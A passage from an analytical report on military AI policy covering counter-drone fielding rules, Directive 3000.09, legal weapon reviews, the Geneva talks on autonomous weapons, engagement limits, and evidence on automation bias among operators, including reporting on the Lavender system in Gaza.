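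| Legal reviews of weapons generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information | Preserves it if reviewers can insist on test results before the 10 days begin |
| Interim or conditional approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk | Preserves it if the approval ends unless new results arrive |

Most of these provisions shorten queues and paperwork, which is the safest way to save time. The rule on safety reviews is harder to apply to AI. A retrained detector may have the same hardware and product name, and nobody can tell without testing whether retraining has created a new risk. Officials could treat every retrained version as a material change until it passes an automated retest.

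The memorandum also requires approving officials to treat delay as an operational risk. They must explain any refusal in a signed statement to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against small drones. If they do not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

Weighing delay is sensible, and the depot's figures show how. Suppose a month of jamming trials would reveal whether the detector has the serious flaw described earlier. If the detector is sound, waiting a month means four more drones arrive without warning. If it is flawed and the force installs it anyway, 12 more arrive without warning over six months than with no detector. The trial is worth the wait if the chance of a flaw is above one in four. Conditional approval may be better than either choice, because the force could install the detector at once and order the guards to keep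 watching the sky while the trial runs.

The rule could still bias officials towards approval. An official who refuses a request has to justify the refusal in writing, but neither the release nor ExecutiveGov's account mentions a similar duty for approvals. Officials may therefore approve doubtful equipment to avoid a dispute. The department could correct this by requiring every approval to list the conditions in which the equipment has not been tested.

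Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that it tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The correction removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to help coordinate reviews before fielding, and it sent completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change, and Vincent gives no indication that it altered the standard of testing.

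The memorandum says it does not authorise breaking the law or compromising safety, and it leaves the rules on using counter-drone systems unchanged. No results have yet been made public on how many approvals it has speeded up or how the approved systems have performed.

### The test methods and range in NSPM-11

NSPM-11, the president's memorandum of June 2026, could make many of these shortcuts easier, because services can reuse each other's results more safely if they test in the same way. It gave the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence until 3 October to submit standard test methods to two senior officials for review. The methods would then be published "where appropriate", so some may remain secret.

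The memorandum called for a plan, due by 3 September, to give national security agencies enough computing power. The plan should include an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Neither the methods nor the plan appears to have been published by early December 2026, though officials may have met both deadlines in private.

Small Wars Journal observes that NSPM-11 assumes speed and safety can proceed in parallel, rather than requiring a system to pass safety checks first. That can work if the testers have the staff and equipment to keep up. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum named no office to lead assurance and directed no funding to it. They add that Congress had separately authorised a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI and a committee to oversee it, and that by August the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three.

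The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the new methods follow that definition, testers will have the demanding job of taking a system beyond its operating envelope. Until the methods appear, programmes testing a chatbot or an agent have to adapt older guidance, because the Pentagon's 2024 manual excludes generative models.

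## What do the rules on human control require?

However thoroughly a force tests a weapon, it still has to decide how much the weapon may do without a person's approval. The main policy for American forces is Directive 3000.09, most recently published as the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. It does not require a person to approve every strike, though people commonly believe it does. A commander can exercise judgment before launch, by choosing where, when and against what to send a weapon that then finds its own targets. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) pointed out that the revised policy still did not forbid developing or deploying autonomous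 weapons.

The word "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's surroundings. That flexibility suits a policy that covers everything from guided missiles to armed robots, but it leaves testers nothing to measure. The directive's other clauses are more useful for testing.

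### The directive clause by clause

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous armed systems. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon. The Maven Smart System recommends targets but does not attack them, so it appears to fall outside the directive even when its recommendation leads to a strike.

Every weapon that the directive covers must go through realistic developmental and operational testing, whichever buying route the programme takes. The tests must give sufficient confidence of three things:

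- The weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.
- It completes its attacks within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator.
- It is robust enough to keep failures, and the harm they cause, to a minimum.

The directive counts jamming, decoys and human error as causes of failure, along with software faults. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, so a weapon does not have to reach the lowest possible risk by never firing. It leaves the Pentagon to decide what level is acceptable.

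The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and give clear steps for switching functions on and off. After initial operational testing, programmes must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. The operational test office, which Hegseth cut in 2025, is responsible for much of the work of setting these standards.

### Which weapons need senior review

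Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. They check the design, the test plans or results, the training and the legal review. The drone depot and the tank-finding model from earlier sections show roughly where the line falls:

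| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A drone that attacks the one tank its operator has selected | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| An interceptor that automatically attacks drones raiding a staffed depot while a guard watches and can stop it | No, because it is supervised local defence against equipment |
| A similar supervised interceptor that protects a deployed uncrewed boat | No, for much the same reason |
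| A device that picks out drones by itself and disables them without lethal or physical force | No |
| The depot's interceptor with nobody supervising it | Yes |
| A munition that searches an area for any tank and attacks it | Yes |

The exemption for local defence covers only "time-critical or saturation attacks", those that leave little time to react or involve too many weapons to handle one by one. Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and a design that allows human judgment.

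The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Putting a prototype into operational use counts as "fielding", so it also requires the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the process. This may be because nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or because the reviews were secret.

The hardest line to draw is what counts as a target the operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of tank does not count as a group. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered and, at 30 km/h, could be anywhere within 10 km, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. The drones would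 have to decide which tanks there belonged to the original formation. The directive does not settle whether the drones may search for those tanks.

### The overdue update and the new targeting doctrine

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. As of 5 December 2026, it does not appear to have published a new text. It may have finished one in private, but until it publishes a replacement, suppliers and allies have only the 2023 version to work from. The 2023 revision was the first major one in more than ten years, according to Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original.

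The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 has a new chapter on the future, which describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. The chapter predicts a move towards AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. According to NDTV, it adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine acknowledges that this raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. An appendix keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use.

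Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told reporters that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If this is accurate, current practice is stricter than the directive. But the department can change its practice without rewriting any rule, and the official did not define "critical". The statement also covers only what the department calls AI, which may not include Patriot and Aegis, two systems that can fire automatically using programmed rules.

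### The Senate committee's draft

Some senators want to put firmer rules into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would make the directive's review process law and spell out what human judgment requires of a system:

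- Operators can supervise it, and have a way to intervene or end an attack.
- Fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control.
- Its controllers receive enough data to monitor it.
- It keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would ban using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets. But it largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

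In July these provisions were still part of a committee draft. To become law they needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

The provision for a record of near misses may be the most valuable to planners, since public accounts of failures rarely include the number of trials or the cause. The rule on intervention would be the hardest to meet. A munition that hunts tanks under heavy jamming may have no link that would let anyone stop it, so a strict reading of the rule could prohibit autonomy where it helps most. A looser reading might accept a timer that ends the search. The committee would also rely on the operational test office to check these weapons, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

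### Legal review of a weapon that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I imposes a separate check. A state that has joined the protocol and is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Its lawyers look at whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at military targets. They can answer the last question for a rifle from its design, but for a weapon that recognises its own targets they need test results, because the answer depends on how often it mistakes a civilian lorry for a tank.

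The United States has not joined the protocol, but its directive requires a legal review whenever a service intends to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. An approved autonomous weapon also needs a new senior review, but only if a substantial change in its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures takes it outside the scope of the original approval. Whether a change requires a new review therefore depends heavily on how precisely officials wrote that approval.

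Suppose lawyers approve a munition that attacks tanks in open farmland, after tests in which it mistook one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a tank. The supplier then retrains it to recognise tanks under nets, and the new version mistakes one lorry in 200. The test results behind the lawyers' decision no longer apply, but an approval that listed only the mission, targets and terrain would still seem to cover the new version, because none of those has changed.

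The legal approval should state the error rates that the lawyers relied on, the test conditions and the software version. If a retest shows that an update stays within those error rates, it can go ahead with a short written confirmation. An update that exceeds them, or adds a new type of target, goes back to the lawyers. Some updates will exceed a limit by chance and be reviewed needlessly, but the alternatives are worse. Reviewing every update would leave crews with outdated software for weeks, and reviewing none would make the first approval meaningless. A model that keeps learning in the field has no fixed version to review, so the simplest safeguard is to freeze its weights during operations and retrain it elsewhere.

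### British policy

Britain's 2022 policy requires human involvement appropriate to the circumstances whenever its forces identify, select and attack targets. The armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the *Financial Times* in May 2026 that it must be possible to take people out of the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries will not work under the same restrictions. He said this did not contradict official policy and that some British missile systems can already find and attack targets with limited human input, according to in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the interview.

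Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) made the change sound larger, reporting that British officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets. The published wording is looser than such a requirement, and a minister could probably permit more autonomy without changing it. Britain's policy has much the same weakness as the American one, because "appropriate" and "depending on the circumstances" let whoever approves each weapon decide the real limits.

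Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, wrote in October that the new British government had committed itself further to its ambitions for AI. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticised Britain's plans because of their implications for human control and because the Ministry of Defence does not record civilian harm. A force that does not record this harm cannot tell whether giving its weapons more autonomy has increased or reduced it.

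### What states agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed common rules for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision.

An expert group finished three years of work at the start of September 2026 by adopting a nonbinding set of elements for a possible instrument. The group's chair explained in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, that the elements include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control, and measures to reduce risk and assign responsibility.

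The description depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its makers designed it to do, as the chair stressed in another United Nations transcript. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends instead on how the weapon is intended to work. A drone that could attack by itself, but whose operators always approve the target, might therefore be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but a lethal autonomous weapon under the United Nations description. Allies who share such a drone should agree on which definition their paperwork follows.

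The United States and Russia secured late changes to the text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The last four omissions matter most to testers, because they are properties that a buyer can try to measure.

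At the review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on rules. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts may also recommend whether the result should be legally binding, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once. It noted that 163 states in a United Nations committee had called for negotiations the month before.

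None of this creates a new treaty duty for now. But a weapon bought today may serve for 20 years, so a planner who expects stricter rules can have the supplier build in limits that the force can tighten later through software. That should cost less than redesigning the weapon.

### Human judgment and human control

Much of the argument in Geneva was over how to describe what people must do. The United States prefers "judgment". In March 2026 it rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. Campaigners want "meaningful human control".

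Neither side's phrase has an agreed definition, but the two differ in emphasis. Judgment is about the decision to use a weapon, while control also concerns what happens afterwards and whether the people responsible can predict the weapon's behaviour and keep it within limits. A commander who thought hard, in good faith, before launching a weapon whose behaviour nobody understands would be exercising judgment, but few people would call it meaningful control.

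In practice the two standards overlap a good deal. The American directive requires that a weapon work as expected and stay within the intended time and area, which is a form of control. "Meaningful control" need not mean steering the weapon throughout its flight, either. When Turkey joined the consensus in September, it put on record that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct control. The larger disagreement is over bans. The ICRC (2026) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military "by nature". A tank is military by nature, whereas a school becomes a military target only if troops use it as, say, a barracks. Here is how two kinds of rule would treat the same weapons:

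| Weapon | US directive | ICRC's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ship defence against missiles | Allowed without senior review | Allowed, with limits on its use |
| Munition that hunts tanks in a set area | Allowed after senior review | Allowed if predictable, with limits on its use |
| Munition that hunts buildings in use as headquarters | No specific ban, but it needs senior and legal review | Banned, because the target is not military by nature |
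| Drone that hunts enemy soldiers | No specific ban, but it needs senior and legal review | Banned |

The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous attacks on people is easier to write into a specification, because a supplier can remove "person" from the list of things a weapon may attack. But it could weaken the defence of a thinly held position during an infantry attack at night, when weapons that do not wait for an operator might be needed most. In the ban's favour, soldiers who are surrendering or wounded, whom the law protects, may be hard to distinguish by sensor from those who are fighting.

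### Should a person approve every attack?

A force could go further than either standard and require a person to approve each engagement. If a school bus stops beside the tank after launch, someone watching live video can notice it and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the value of the target, as the law requires. Individual approval can also limit the damage from a software flaw that the munitions share, because an operator who sees the first one attack a tractor can refuse the next nine attacks. It also leaves a record of who decided. These benefits depend on operators having the time and information to catch mistakes, which the evidence on people working with automation calls into question.

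The case against requiring a person to approve each shot is strongest for defence. Suppose 40 drones reach a base within two minutes and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot. One operator can approve 12 shots, so 28 drones get through. Four operators could just about keep up if they divided the drones perfectly. Fast missiles leave less time. A missile that flies at 700 metres a second and appears over the horizon 25 km from a ship arrives in 36 seconds, and the interceptor needs part of that time to reach it. A crew might have time to approve a shot at one such missile, but probably not separate shots at ten.

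That argument does not extend to every autonomous weapon. A ship's crew under attack knows roughly where the threat is coming from and must act within seconds, whereas a munition searching for tanks behind the front can usually wait. Civilian lorries are also common on roads near a front line, while very few civilian objects fly towards a warship at 700 metres a second. The American exemption for supervised local defence follows this distinction fairly well, although the Patriot shootdowns show that defensive weapons can also kill the wrong people. A sensible compromise is to require approval for each engagement in normal conditions and let the commander switch to automatic fire during a mass attack, with a timer to switch it off again.

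Jamming creates a harder problem for weapons used to attack, because individual approval needs a working link. Semafor notes that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. Under an absolute rule, a force would have to call off such attacks or accept losing many drones before they find a target. Carns's point about adversaries has some merit here, since an enemy without the rule would keep attacking, but it shows only that the rule puts a force at a disadvantage. To decide whether to accept that disadvantage, the force also needs to know how often its weapon attacks the wrong target, including its own troops.

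### Limits a planner can specify

A commander who cannot approve each attack can still decide in advance what the weapon may attack, where and how many times, and how long it may search. The expert group's draft of December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, included limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. A later draft, which Human Rights Watch discussed in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), had a similar list. Engineers can build and test such limits whatever states finally agree.

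For the munition that hunts tanks, a planner might write:

| Limit | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Place | It attacks only inside a box of 5 km² that the commander has drawn, and breaks off if its position could be wrong by more than 100 metres | Fly it towards the edge of the box while jamming satellite navigation |
| Time | It stops searching 20 minutes after launch | Reveal a tank in minute 21 |
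| Target type | It attacks tanks and self-propelled guns, and never people | Mix in lorries, tractors, ambulances and dummies of people |
| Number | It attacks once, and one approval covers no more than three munitions | Try to launch a fourth without a new approval |
| Failure | If it reaches a limit, it flies to a chosen safe place and lands without exploding | Trigger each limit in turn, with the radio link cut |

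Tighter limits on where and how long the weapon can search reduce the number of civilians it encounters. Suppose it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank, and each mistake is independent. An area of 20 km² contains 40 civilian vehicles, and another 60 drive in over the next hour. A munition that searches the whole area for an hour could encounter all 100, with about a 10% chance of mistaking at least one for a tank. If the commander allows only a quarter of that area and 20 minutes, and traffic falls in proportion to the area, the munition encounters about 15 vehicles and the chance drops to 1.5%. It will also find fewer tanks, particularly if they are moving, so a small search area is practical only when the commander has a recent report of where they are.

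The limit on target type is the least dependable of the four, because it relies on the model whose errors the planner is trying to contain. Simple, separate software can enforce the limits on time and area however badly the model performs, although the area limit still needs a good estimate of the munition's position.

The cap on numbers limits how often a shared flaw can repeat a mistake, though it does not make the first mistake less likely. Munitions that have lost contact with each other cannot keep a common count of their attacks, so the unit would have to enforce the cap at the launcher by sending three at a time and checking what they hit before approving more.

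## Do operators catch the machine's errors?

Requiring a person to approve each attack gives no protection if that person approves whatever the machine recommends. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to trust it. Either can lead to deaths, as when Patriot crews fired on aircraft that their computer had misclassified, and when the crew of USS Vincennes misread a correct display.

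### How many false alarms get past a reviewer

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 objects, 10 of them hostile. It finds 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. On average it raises 59 alarms, about 50 of them false. A person then reviews each alarm before anyone fires.

| Reviewer | False alarms approved | Hostile objects approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
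| Approves everything | 49.5 | 9.5 | 84% |
| Rejects 50% of false alarms | 24.8 | 9.5 | 72% |
| Rejects 90% of false alarms | 5.0 | 9.5 | 34% |
| Rejects 90% of false alarms and 20% of correct ones | 5.0 | 7.6 | 39% |

If a reviewer rejects nine in ten false alarms and approves every correct alarm, a third of the alarms they approve are still false. For the careless reviewer, the share is nearly three-quarters. Neither can catch the hostile objects that the detector missed, because those never appear in the queue.

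### An experiment in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. The experiment surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They first practised on five pictures and learned after each one whether they were right.

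Ten harder rounds followed, with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

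People with a moderate background in AI, scored on their knowledge, familiarity and experience, relied on the AI most. They changed their answers after AI advice in 25% of rounds, compared with about 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. The result for people with the most background is the least certain, since only 25 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

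Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

These figures measure how often people switched answers, not how often they made mistakes. Someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one is using the machine well. The experiment's results on accurate use are more encouraging about knowledge of AI. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, accurate use of the AI's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

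The design probably also made people more careful than they would be at work, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. An operator reviewing an alarm normally sees the machine's answer first and may never form their own.

### Cadets and soldiers

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

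In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time and members of the public 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates estimated by a statistical model, after adjusting for differences between the groups, were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

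On this measure the cadets resisted about 92% of the wrong advice, close to the rate for the stricter reviewer in the example. But they did so in a short online task, with the evidence in front of them and their own answer already recorded. The measure also does not count cases where the machine confirmed a mistake a cadet had already made.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, which is plausible but far from proven. In their model, neither a person's background in AI nor their practice score predicted whether they followed wrong advice. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers who earned bonus points for taking part.

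The cadets did pay more attention than the comparison group to evidence about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested, while the comparison group hardly reacted.

The study also reports that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, and counts this as algorithm aversion. The figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% appears to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and so had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

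Stronger evidence of aversion comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real targeting tool and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it closed when participants had more detailed information about the target. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

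This study seriously challenges the common assumption that soldiers defer to machines. It does not show that they would catch a machine's errors, because a person can trust software less than a colleague and still approve most of the wrong targets it suggests. Participants also knew that nobody would die. Shereshevsky himself asks readers to treat a single study with caution.

### The reported reviews in Gaza

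Reports from Israel's war in Gaza describe reviewers who checked far less than the soldiers in that experiment. *'Lavender'*, Abraham's April 2024 investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, cited six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said software called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

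The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and found 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

A check of that kind could not catch most of the errors the sources described. Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name, and many of them would have been men. The 90% accuracy figure may not have held either. One officer said that the army attacked people with lower scores on days without enough targets, and that looser definitions of a Hamas operative brought in more police and civil defence staff. If one in ten of 37,000 entries were wrong, 3,700 people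 would have been wrongly listed, but this is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the size of the list kept changing and the army did not necessarily attack everyone on it.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied these claims in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), published by The Guardian. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. The first statement is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture, obtained by Abraham, in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described ranking people by their resemblance to known militants. He too said that people make the final decisions.

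Later reporting supports part of each account. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), written for the *Washington Post*, draws on interviews with more than a dozen people. According to the version in the NZ Herald, vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours, much longer than 20 seconds. But two sources said the army had started requiring only one piece of human intelligence, instead of two, to confirm a Lavender prediction. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any confirmation, and another source said that at times the only check was that the target was male.

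Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation as a sign that the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, but that goes too far, because practice could have varied between units and over time. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems. The IDF and the anonymous sources could both be accurate about the amount of checking, because the IDF's statement mostly describes what its rules require, while the sources describe what people did.

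Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations. A reviewer who consulted only those tools would have had little chance of noticing these flaws.

If the sources are right, automation bias is only part of the explanation. They said that officers had to treat Lavender's output much like an order, and that commanders kept demanding more targets. An analyst who follows such an instruction may still doubt the software. This could also explain why Israeli personnel seemed wary of AI in an experiment, where nobody was pressing them for targets. Training individuals to be more sceptical would do little if they were ordered to stop checking.

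### Remedies and the evidence for them

There is limited direct evidence that giving operators more time helps them catch the machine's errors. In the nine-country experiment, people given AI advice switched answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. In those rounds they had less time and more of the aircraft was hidden, so it is unclear how much the time mattered. More time also helps little without evidence that the machine did not use, and such evidence was missing in both the Tornado and Minab cases.

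*Showing uncertainty* can help, depending on how the software does it. For the detector in the example, the display could show that about one in six alarms like this is real. A soldier told Dwoskin about a tool in Gaza that reduced an estimate of civilians to a traffic light. It showed green when occupancy was 25% or less, so a building that normally housed 40 people could be green with ten still inside. The estimate came from counting mobile phones and did not account for dead batteries or children without phones. The commander would have learned much more from a range, such as "5 to 20 people", than from a colour.

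Explanations are riskier because they can make operators trust a machine too much. More detail made the Israeli personnel as willing to approve a machine's target as a human's, which is an improvement only if the machine's targets are as reliable. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best made users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. One way to do this is to hide the machine's answer until the operator has recorded their own, as both aircraft experiments did. Operators can do this for a few dozen alarms, but not for a search through a million images.

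*A second check* is much more valuable if it is independent of the first. Suppose two people each reject half of the false alarms, and the force fires only if both approve. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 12 of the 50 false alarms get through. If both look at the same picture and are fooled by the same things, 25 get through, as many as with one reviewer. The second person should therefore use a different source and not know what the first decided. Adding a reviewer also blocks more correct alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly reject 20% of them, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve only 64%. Neither aircraft experiment tested a second reviewer, so the case for adding one rests on arithmetic and on accidents like the one in Minab.

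Reviewers also need to know where a recommendation came from. Former officials told Dwoskin that reports to senior Israeli commanders did not distinguish findings by algorithms from findings by people. A commander might then mistake a machine's prediction and an analyst's report based on it for two independent sources.

*Training on known failures* has some indirect support from the West Point results, and the Patriot crews' lack of practice with false alarms shows what can happen without it. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* recommends simulations that teach commanders to recognise when a system is behaving abnormally, along with procedures that encourage critical use. It cites the IDF as a model but does not report a trial. In the nine-country results, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it most, so a one-day introduction could make a crew more trusting without making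 it better at spotting errors. A course should let trainees see the particular system fail, and test whether they notice.

A supervisor can check whether a reviewer is paying attention by using *planted errors*. For example, the supervisor mixes 20 known false alarms into the queue and requires the reviewer to reject at least 16. Someone who normally rejects 90% of false alarms will pass about 96% of the time, and someone who rejects half will pass less than 1% of the time. The supervisor should plant correct alarms as well, or reviewers could pass by rejecting everything. On a live system, separate software has to remove the planted alarms before they can reach a weapon. The test works only while the planted errors look like real ones.

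### Limits on workload

These checks take time, and AI can produce targets much faster than people can review them. Israel's former chief of staff, Aviv Kohavi, said that analysts used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel, software that mainly recommends buildings and other sites as targets, produced 100 a day. According to The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence officer said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

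Whether that is true depends on the pace commanders want. Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, it takes 37,000 hours, or about 15 eight-hour days for the 300 or so soldiers who reportedly staffed Israel's target centre early in the war. Those soldiers had other work, and some of the information would have gone out of date during a longer review. Still, the calculation suggests that the bombing could have continued at a slower pace with longer reviews.

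A force can set a minimum review time and a maximum number of decisions per shift, and let alarms queue when there are too many to review within those limits. Commanders then have to add staff or attack fewer targets instead of quietly shortening the checks. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, so American buyers would have to write such limits themselves.

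The limit could also apply to the kind of target. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany worry that AI will lead forces to attack far more lawful targets than before, simply because they can find them. One of their suggestions is to allow AI-assisted strikes only against high-value targets. That would shorten the queue of targets, although deciding who counts as high-value would be difficult.

A cap on decisions would not work for air defence during a mass attack, when the force has to rely on limits it set beforehand.

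### When operators ignore correct warnings

A reviewer who has seen five false alarms for every real one has reason to be sceptical, and may start to dismiss alarms without looking. In the example, a reviewer who rejects 20% of correct alarms lets through about two hostile objects for every 1,000 objects examined, besides the occasional one the detector misses. At a depot under drone attack, the hostile objects that get through could do more damage than all the false alarms.

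Measures against automation bias encourage people to reject alarms, which can make them reject more real ones. Such measures include warnings about the machine's faults, a second person with a veto and penalties for approving a planted error. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public but were no better at accepting correct advice, and they conclude that the two problems may need different remedies. A unit should therefore track how often its reviewers accept false alarms and how often they reject real ones, and tell them afterwards which of the alarms they rejected were real.

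Reducing false alarms helps with both problems. If engineers cut the detector's false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, it raises about 19 alarms per 1,000 objects, and half of them are real. Reviewers then have three times as long for each alarm and more reason to take it seriously. Even the careless reviewer, who rejects only half of the false alarms, would let about five through, as many as the careful reviewer did with the original detector. Raising the alert threshold alone would make the detector miss more hostile objects, so the engineers would also need better data or sensors.

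## How can a unit keep operating when its AI fails or is withdrawn?

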